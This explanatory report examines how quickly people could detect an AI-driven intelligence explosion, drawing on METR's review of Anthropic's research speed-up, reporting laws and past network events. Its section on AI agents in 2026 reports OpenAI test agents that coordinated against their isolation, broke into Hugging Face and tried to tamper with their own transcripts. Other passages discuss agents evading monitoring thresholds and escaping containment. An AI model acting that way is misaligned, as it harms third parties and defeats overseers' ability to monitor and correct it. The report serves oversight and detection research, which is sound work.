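Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside could use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi argues that the internal models rule out the view that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He says someone could still argue for that view from the public models alone. This is good evidence for the pessimist's third premise, because the data that would settle the matter were inside the company.

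An average over a year also can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. In the smooth version of the seventeen-month example, progress over the first twelve months averages 1.8 times the starting pace, well within METR's interval, but by month 12 the pace is 3.6 times the starting one. A single jump to 1.8 times would produce the same average. The example assumes full automation, which Anthropic doesn't have, so the match isn't evidence that its research is on that curve, though the average alone doesn't rule it out. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further.

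METR was more confident that computing power for training had not caused the speed-up, because Anthropic's had not begun to grow faster. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if a company were working at twice its old pace, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8 times the old pace.

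Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May report on its own survey, METR (2026) had already warned that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

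Employees also told METR that AI mainly helped people work faster and did not yet contribute much on its own, which fits the 26% figure. If research consisted of tasks done one after another, and AI systems completed 26% of the work instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. This rough calculation suggests that in 2026 most of the speed-up came from assistance that the index of AI-led work does not count.

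A twofold speed-up does not count as onset, because people still did essential work and the computing power for training kept growing. METR also looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data that would hold back progress over the following twelve months. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in the result.

### A factor of two

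Anthropic's own threshold is a speed-up of about this size, a doubling of the rate of progress. The company measures it against the pace of 2018 to 2024, according to the March paper by Chan and colleagues. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace.

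METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, interpreted the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also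 said that the public report understated the acceleration.

This was the second report in a year that METR had criticised. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before full automation. The omission matters because an intelligence explosion would probably begin with a partial speed-up like this.

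### How long outsiders waited

These reports provide real numbers for the first two delays. METR dates the change in pace to October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later. In the smooth version of the seventeen-month example, someone who learned of an acceleration thirteen months after it began would have less than four months left before the model's limit.

Much of that time was detection delay, since nobody could have measured a year's average after two months. The reporting delay was shorter and varied widely. METR published its report one week after its work at Anthropic ended, but twelve weeks after that work began. Outsiders waited nearly four months for METR's view that the mid-July models might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had published a lower estimate of the speed-up, at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

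The public received METR's conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

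McCandlish's second reason is serious, because the data that would best show an acceleration may also help competitors produce one. But readers can't check a trusted evaluator's summary the way they could check the data, and METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR did at least have the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed.

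Anthropic invited this assessment. For companies that don't invite one, outsiders depend on what the law requires.

### What the law requires

Rules in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

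These delays are short compared with a window of many months. But the deadlines cover only incidents, so none would apply if a company's AI systems began to accelerate their own development and nothing went wrong.

SB 53 comes closest to covering the case. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to send the state summaries of those assessments every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The three-month schedule could lengthen the reporting delay by as much as three months, and the company would still decide what to measure. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either inadequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

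*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in American and European rules. First, it is often unclear whether a rule applies to a system the company never releases. Second, rules tend to require an assessment at a fixed point, such as before release, although a company may keep changing a system it uses internally. Third, regulators know much less than the company about which internal systems exist and what they do.

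The second gap would be especially troublesome in a software explosion. If software quality doubled every month, it would rise eightfold in three months. An assessment that was accurate at the start of a quarter would then describe a much weaker system than the one that existed at the end.

The standard reports that Chan and colleagues want governments to require would also contain the data economists need to estimate r, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Companies whose AI systems are most capable at AI research would face the strictest requirements. Such rules could shorten the reporting delay to whatever interval the law set, if regulators had the staff to read the reports.

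### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear prediction of what companies would do with systems able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

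The most common reason for secrecy was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. If a company sells its best research system, its rivals can buy it too. In 10 interviews, people mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One former company researcher thought $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in salaries. Some also worried that competitors could copy a released system's abilities or that other people would misuse them.

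Those who expected release mostly gave financial reasons. Companies have to show investors growing revenue, and a start-up founder thought researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they forget this. Others expected employees to leak important milestones, or companies to boast about them. People in seven interviews thought governments might step in, and one researcher at a leading company said the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself.

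These interviews illustrate researchers' arguments but don't measure how common each view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed to take part, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Companies may also combine secrecy with release. One PhD student expected them to keep their largest models private and sell smaller ones trained to imitate them. Customers would then see regular progress, but only the company would know how far ahead the larger model was.

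## How long events in networks have gone unnoticed

Auditors can use company records to detect only what happens inside a company. If the improvement were spread over a network of machines with many owners, they would have no obvious place to monitor it from. Nobody has seen runaway improvement in either setting. But researchers have measured how long people took to notice other fast or quiet events in networks, and in 2026 several such events involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and code.

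### A runaway without a laboratory

Vinge, who suggested that a large network might "wake up", thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, was progressing faster than any other route to superhuman intelligence and might get there first. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. He believed the computers of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that administrators gave each other there. He also thought most people who improved such tools did not realise they were raising intelligence, so people might build a superhuman intelligence this way without knowing it.

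In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make a similar case for AI agents. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law stored knowledge in institutions. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and compare its growth to a city's.

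Their main experimental evidence comes from a study they cite as their own, on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While working on a problem, the models produced something like a debate between several points of view, though nobody had trained them to do so, and strengthening this debate made their answers more accurate. The debate takes place inside one model, which can run in one data centre, so the study supports the idea that good reasoning resembles a conversation, but not the further claim that the next leap will be spread across society.

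Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Chan and colleagues do. The earlier explosions on their list took many generations, and they say that the next one is in a sense already here. A change like that might have no starting point to detect. Their most useful example for detection is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole. An agent, or a person working with agents, could do a small job in a network without knowing what the network had become able to do.

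### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Their patchwork hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

In one example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. A group that could do this across enough kinds of task would have general ability, even though each member was a specialist.

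They expect such groups to form because the best models cost too much for most jobs, which leaves room for many cheaper specialists. Shared standards also help agents find and use each other. As long as connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards.

The change could be gradual or sudden. It would be sudden if, for example, someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to agents. The group could then do much more than the day before, but tests of individual agents would give the same results because no single agent had changed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI immediately, and that there might be no clear moment at which it arrived.

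One proposal for detecting a technological singularity inside a network is to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. The proposal also involves looking for stable groups whose members exchange a lot of information. For example, if 20 agents out of 1,000 sent 5% of their messages to each other in January and 60% in March, that would be a reason to look at what those 20 were doing.

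Monitoring each agent and each pair of agents can miss a group that is turning into something more capable. In the financial example, every exchange looks ordinary because it is just one agent asking another for a document or a calculation. No one could check every possible group, since a network of 1,000 agents has about 500,000 pairs but 41 billion groups of four. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its own architecture monitors individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs but has no way to detect such a group.

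Counting agents is also unreliable, because people can delete and restart them, and agents can copy themselves or create others to work for them. Agents may learn to stay just below a known alarm threshold, for example by sending 99 messages a second when the alarm is set at 100. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some thresholds secret.

Some researchers argue that a network of AI agents could be easier to supervise than a single AGI, because messages between agents are easier to inspect than the calculations inside a model. That is plausible for the network they propose, a controlled marketplace with registered agents and permanent logs. But the marketplace is a plan for the future, and many of its parts still need development. Without it, each company would see only the messages that passed through its own machines.

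### Why the computing power is in one place

The programs that coordinate a task in a network of agents may run on thousands of ordinary computers, but they usually send their hardest questions to a large model in a company's data centre. That company can count the requests even if it doesn't know what they are for. If a model's weights are public, however, anyone with enough chips can run it without the developer seeing the requests.

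Self-improvement needs far more computing power than everyday use does, because it involves running experiments and training new models. In 2003, a computer worm called Slammer took over at least 75,000 machines (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). If a modern worm took over the same number, and each had a chip as powerful as an Nvidia H100, which very few ordinary computers have, together they would have less than 40% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site, and about 0.5% of the world's AI chips. They would also have to exchange results over the internet, which is much slower than the connections inside a data centre.

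A network could still improve without any training if someone found a better way to divide up the work. But these gains would soon run out, as Ord argues the gains from rewriting the program around an unchanged model would. So the sudden jump that Tomašev and colleagues describe could happen across a network, but growth that kept accelerating would probably need large training runs in data centres, where somebody owns the machines and keeps records.

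Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable systems might escape from a company and keep running on other people's machines as a network that is hard to contain. Such a network could do great damage without improving itself. But the data centres of a few companies are still the most likely place to notice a runaway.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. CAIDA (2003), a centre that studies internet traffic, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm slowed down after about three minutes because its copies were using up the available bandwidth, but it infected more than 90% of vulnerable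 machines within ten minutes.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer was also easy to block, because its traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that hardly anything important depended on. If it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

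Slammer was also impossible to overlook, because it caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre near Seattle. This happened mostly because infected machines kept sending out copies long after they had run out of machines to infect. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped once it had spread and then waited. They estimate that if Slammer had been active for only ten minutes, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

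There had been warnings before Slammer spread. Three of the researchers who later studied it had predicted very fast worms on theoretical grounds. In July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, a security researcher found the weakness it used, and Microsoft released a patch before the worm struck. Anyone who installed the patch in those six months did not need to react within ten minutes.

How much an hour's delay matters depends on how fast a process grows. Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so an hour was less than two of its doublings, but it was more than 400 times as long as Slammer's initial doubling time. In the seventeen-month example of a software explosion, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and even the tenth takes about 12 days. Slammer is therefore a good model for a takeoff lasting minutes or hours, such as Bostrom's fast takeoff, but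 a poor one for the software explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, in which people would have time to react after noticing. In either case, finding a process that stays quiet can take much longer than the process itself.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 600 points in five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Futures trader charged for alleged role in 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015). The fall was visible as it happened on screens all over the world, but traders and regulators didn't know what had caused it.

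A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. and applied to the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared and prices stabilised. Drum (2010), who quoted this account from the regulators' report, was alarmed that the events no longer happened at human speed.

Explaining the crash took much longer. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, and the stock market regulator, the SEC, jointly wrote *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The CFTC's page for the report lists preliminary findings on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and full findings on 30 September, almost five months after it. According to the *New York Times* summary that Drum quoted, the report attributed the plunge to one firm's aggressive attempt to hedge its investments, not to market manipulation.

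On 21 April 2015, the CFTC (2015) announced charges of price manipulation against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, and alleged that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The two accounts may be compatible, because one firm's sale can set off a crash in a market that someone else has already made fragile. Still, regulators with access to trading records took almost five years to bring a charge that changed the public account of a five-minute crash.

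An intelligence explosion could be even harder to explain, because researchers would have fewer records from fewer companies and no earlier case for comparison. But the trading pause worked even though nobody knew the cause, because the exchange only had to detect that prices were moving too fast and had already decided how to respond.

### Crashes that nobody saw

Some market events are over before anyone could see them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched price records for crashes and spikes that lasted less than a second and a half. An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), gives their criteria. They counted a crash if a share's price fell at least ten times without rising in between and lost more than 0.8% in total. They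 defined spikes the same way, but for rising prices.

"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. Two of its examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities the fastest a person can notice something and react is about one second.

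The events changed at about this limit. The sizes of those lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a regular pattern in which large price changes are rarer than small ones. Prices usually follow this pattern over longer periods. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the sizes no longer fit the pattern. They interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, though they allow that there might be other explanations.

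They also offer a model of why the machines would cause so many sudden moves. Each trader, human or machine, looks at the last m price changes, recorded only as up or down, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies for responding to them. Let N be the number of traders. The behaviour of the market depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

η is the ratio of strategies to traders. Few traders follow the same strategy when η is greater than 1, but when it is less than 1, they crowd into the same strategies and unintentionally act together. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little information, which makes m small and pushes η below 1.

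With 1,000 traders who each look at the last ten price changes, there are 2,048 strategies, so η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is about 2. The paper's approximate formulas then give price fluctuations of about 23 units. If the traders look at only the last three changes, there are 16 strategies and the fluctuations rise to between 144 and 204. Doubling the number of traders doubles the fluctuations when η is well below 1, but multiplies them by only about 1.4 when η is well above 1.

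Nobody has shown that AI agents behave like this. But Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a network may be copies of a single model, and copies could easily respond to the same information in the same way. If they did, the network's behaviour might change abruptly, and its earlier average behaviour would have given little warning.

These market events happened too fast for anyone to watch, but researchers found them years later because the exchanges had kept millisecond records. The ten companies whose shares had the most ultrafast events were all financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues suggest a link with the 2008 financial collapse and compare the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage. They noticed this pattern only in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the events could have served as a warning.

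### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. Instead, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board and acted outside the limits OpenAI had set.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly said who was responsible. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. To make that connection, someone had to match evidence from outside OpenAI with the company's internal records.

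The agents were also a small version of the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues worry about, though there is no sign that they improved themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A person reading one item a minute for eight hours a day would need almost five months to read them all. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so an automatic count could have raised an alarm at the first message between them, without anyone reading it.

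It would have needed a reliable record, though, and Chan and colleagues write that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Companies would rely on the same kind of record to detect a software explosion, so they would need to keep copies that the agents could not change.

Of four cases, the Hugging Face attack became known the fastest. The table gives the dates and the delays calculated from them. Where only a disclosure date is known, the company must have discovered the event by then, possibly much earlier.

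| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August | 5 days from the start of the attack |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
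| Google's evaluations | May | By September | September | 3 to 5 months |

The Medicare case shows two separate delays more clearly than the other cases do. Discovery took between six and eleven weeks, depending on which day in August it happened. The news then took at least another ten days, and perhaps as many as forty, to reach the Australian government, which was responsible for the portal.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had found three of its models responsible for breaches at three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. A company that runs a test is unusually likely to notice when something goes wrong, because it chose the task and can keep a full record. Even so, the public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. The available dates don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed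 the problem and how much it spent investigating or preparing its statement.

Four cases are too few for a reliable average, but they count against the assumption that developers would immediately know what their agents were doing. They support the pessimistic view better than Slammer does, because they involved AI systems at leading developers.

### Missing cases and missing victims

None of these events involved runaway self-improvement, which might be harder to notice. Slammer disrupted other people's networks, and the agents broke into a company that had its own reasons to investigate. If a company's AI systems improved themselves faster and faster on its own machines, no outsider would have a break-in to report, and the company might be pleased with the results.

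A runaway, however, would last longer than a break-in. It would affect one experiment after another for months while employees worked alongside it. They could miss a single unusual message and still notice that projects which used to take a month now took a week. Someone inside the company might therefore suspect something soon, even if it took far longer to show that the acceleration was sustaining itself.

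Discovery times are also misleading because they only include events that someone discovered. Suppose people find 30 of 100 intrusions within ten days, another 30 later and the remaining 40 never. The median time to discovery is then about ten days, even though 70 of the 100 were still undetected on the tenth day. The problem is worse for recent events. If an AI agent did something in September 2026 that takes nine months to discover, it won't appear in any list before June 2027.

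Such delays matter more the later they occur. The twelve-week delay in the Medicare case is about a sixth of the seventeen months in the software example. A delay that long at the start would still leave people more than a year. After the sixth doubling, it would use up most of the 3.6 months left before the model's limit, and after the ninth it would be longer than the time remaining.

In several of these cases, people saw an effect long before they understood its cause. The fall in share prices was obvious within minutes, but regulators took months to explain it. Hugging Face knew about a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. People could also notice faster AI progress before they understand what is causing it. METR, for example, could estimate the speed-up at Anthropic but only guess how much of it was due to AI.

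## When evidence counts as an alarm

Anthropic and METR had the same private figures on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but they disagreed about what the figures meant.

Some writers think a real singularity would spare people this kind of argument, because nobody could mistake it for anything else.

### Could people miss a singularity?

Vinge thought people could not detect a singularity inside computer networks in time to respond. In an interview quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), he suggested two signs. Things would happen that no human could explain, and you might meet people who said the singularity had happened and who could outperform you at everything. According to Gizmodo's *This Is What It Feels Like to Pass Through A Singularity*, he also expected the landscape to change, with mountains where there had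 been ocean.

Signs like these would come too late to be a warning, since people would presumably have lost control well before anything raised a mountain range. Vinge was less confident about detecting the beginning. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts for years and whose start and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. On his view, then, people would have time to act only in a soft takeoff, when they might still disagree about whether it had begun.

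Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, thinks people would recognise such a change only afterwards. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards at the present, whenever the present is. If a quantity doubles every year, half the height of its curve comes from the last year shown, whether the graph ends in 1800 or today. Ray Kurzweil's chart of major historical events stopped some thirty years before Kelly wrote. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening right then.

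That is a good reason to distrust a steep exponential curve. It doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, as in the seventeen-month example, because the curve heads for a date that stays the same if someone redraws the graph three months later.

Kelly also argues that people inside a transition can't see it. He says nobody around a campfire 100,000 years ago could have suddenly announced that they were all talking, because people acquired language too smoothly to notice. He expects the next hundred years to feel equally ordinary while something new takes shape. But language probably developed over many generations, and nobody kept records. If years of AI research were squeezed into months, the researchers would remember how long an experiment used to take.

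The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the singularity in the past. In a passage reprinted by The New Atlantis, he identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. Technology had grown in ways nobody could forecast and had transformed how people lived. Markets and bureaucracies had become vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Alan Jacobs, who quoted the passage, admired it but replied that a singularity people can fail to notice, or can debate, is not the one its believers hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (The eschaton is the end of the world in Christian theology.)

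| Writer | What the singularity is | Would people notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | The arrival of superhuman intelligence | Yes, though perhaps not at the start |
| Kelly | A shift to a new level of organisation, as with language | Only afterwards |
| Shalizi | The upheaval of the industrial age | It is plain in hindsight, but few people call it a singularity |
| Jacobs | The event its believers hope for | Yes, or it would not be that event |

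Shalizi and Vinge mostly disagree about what the word "singularity" means. Both could accept that industry had transformed the world by 1918 and that no superhuman intelligence of Vinge's kind existed then. Kelly and Vinge disagree about what would happen, since Kelly expects life to go on seeming ordinary and Vinge expects events that nobody can explain.

Jacobs's reply works for a singularity that people hope for, but much less well for one that consists of losing control. People discover they can no longer steer something when they try to, so if nobody tries, they could lose control without noticing.

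### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that people would keep disagreeing about whether AGI was near until almost the moment it arrived. Most of the argument also applies to the onset of an intelligence explosion.

In an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

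Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. When a danger is ambiguous, people don't want to look frightened. Each of them tries to appear calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.
2. A fire alarm gets people out because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. It does this even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.
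3. Every sign that AGI is close will be open to argument. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.
4. Leading researchers have said what would convince them, and it would come too late. They want to see how to build AGI with current tools, or to stop finding their work difficult, or to be impressed by how intelligent an AI system is in conversation. Yudkowsky thinks this last condition amounts to having AGI already.
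5. So no event before AGI will make it common knowledge that the time has come to act, and people who wait for one will wait too long.

For the third step, he gives examples of experts who misjudged their own work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

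Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong in the same direction, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. In the Fermi case, he writes that three months before the chain reaction, Fermi had access to all the results and could see how to produce it, while people outside the project probably still thought it was decades away. An insider's warning three months ahead would be valuable if it reached someone who could act on it.

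His evidence about AI researchers is mixed. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other predicted that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50% and 60%, but a paper from around that time reported up to 70%, so the prediction already looked less safe, though it had not failed.

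Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers. One group estimated that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 44 years. Another group, asked when all occupations could be fully automated, estimated 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they were guessing. But a reader of his essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for individual jobs, and may have chosen a late date for all jobs to be consistent with those answers.

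### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led that survey, partly agrees with Yudkowsky's essay. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she accepts that fear of looking foolish probably makes people less cautious, but she doesn't think they need an alarm to overcome it.

Real fire alarms often don't work as his second step says. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another experiment, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace discusses the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, in which ten people died, all in the restaurant. Some had apparently been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying. An alarm may have rung for four minutes, but she isn't sure whether it rang in time to help.

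Grace thinks alarms may work, when they do, for the simpler reason that they provide evidence independent of anyone's own judgement. Someone who might look nervous getting up because of a faint smell has an excuse when an alarm is ringing.

More importantly, she thinks people usually respond to dangers without a single event that settles the matter for everyone at once. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people raise the problem early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. If most people believed the world was flat, they could come to agree that it was round in the same gradual way.

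The years since 2017 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Talking about the danger became less embarrassing, although no single event had settled the argument. By 2026, researchers at leading AI companies were publicly urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

But Grace's process may be too slow. She says it doesn't look obviously up to the challenge, and under her model concern will grow more slowly than it should. Nine years passed between Yudkowsky's essay and the proposals of 2026, and in the seventeen-month example people would have less than a fifth of that time. They could therefore respond too late just by changing their minds at their usual pace, even if Yudkowsky is wrong that they will be paralysed.

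### Theories that fit the same data

Embarrassment is not the only obstacle. Experts who speak freely can also look at the same data and disagree.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts on the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in at least some important areas.

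They describe four ways that automation could go:

- **Explosion.** AI systems do more and more of the research, each improvement helps them take over further tasks, and the gain in productivity grows from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI systems take over the research in the same way, but the results are too small to keep improvement going.
- **Bottleneck.** AI systems take over some kinds of work, such as programming, but never the rest, so people's share of the work limits the pace.
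- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Early data could look much the same under all four theories. AI systems would write more of the code, run more of the experiments and save researchers time. The theories differ most in their predictions about the last tasks to be automated, so the evidence that could best distinguish them arrives last.

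Each camp can also explain away results that seem to count against it. Suppose AI systems are bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may conclude that the systems lack general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software that connects them to the computer and expect rapid improvement once engineers fix it. If AI systems then take over a larger share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees the start of an acceleration. The other may reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so progress will soon stall.

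Both replies are defensible. If nobody has hit a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or it may lie further ahead. METR had the same difficulty when it looked for limits on Anthropic's progress.

A new measurement can settle a dispute only if the two sides expected different results. Suppose one theory gives a 90% chance that the automated share of research will double this year, and the other gives 85%. Someone who thought the theories equally likely, and then saw the share double, should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to only about 51%, even though the measurement was accurate and important.

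It would help more to check, as Toner and colleagues suggest, whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI systems can't do. That would support the "expanding pie" view. They also rank research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with new ideas to choosing a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and progress there might not show until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they propose measuring how long AI systems take to get from one level to the next.

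People who agreed that AI systems had taken over AI research might still disagree about whether this was an emergency. Some workshop participants thought that systems able to do such research would soon succeed at most other things. Others thought that AI systems would need a great deal of new data, or slow trial and error, before they had much effect outside AI companies.

Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so two people could accept every figure in a company's records and still disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

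### Two early announcements

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that "the takeoff has started". He added that so far it was much less strange than one might have expected.

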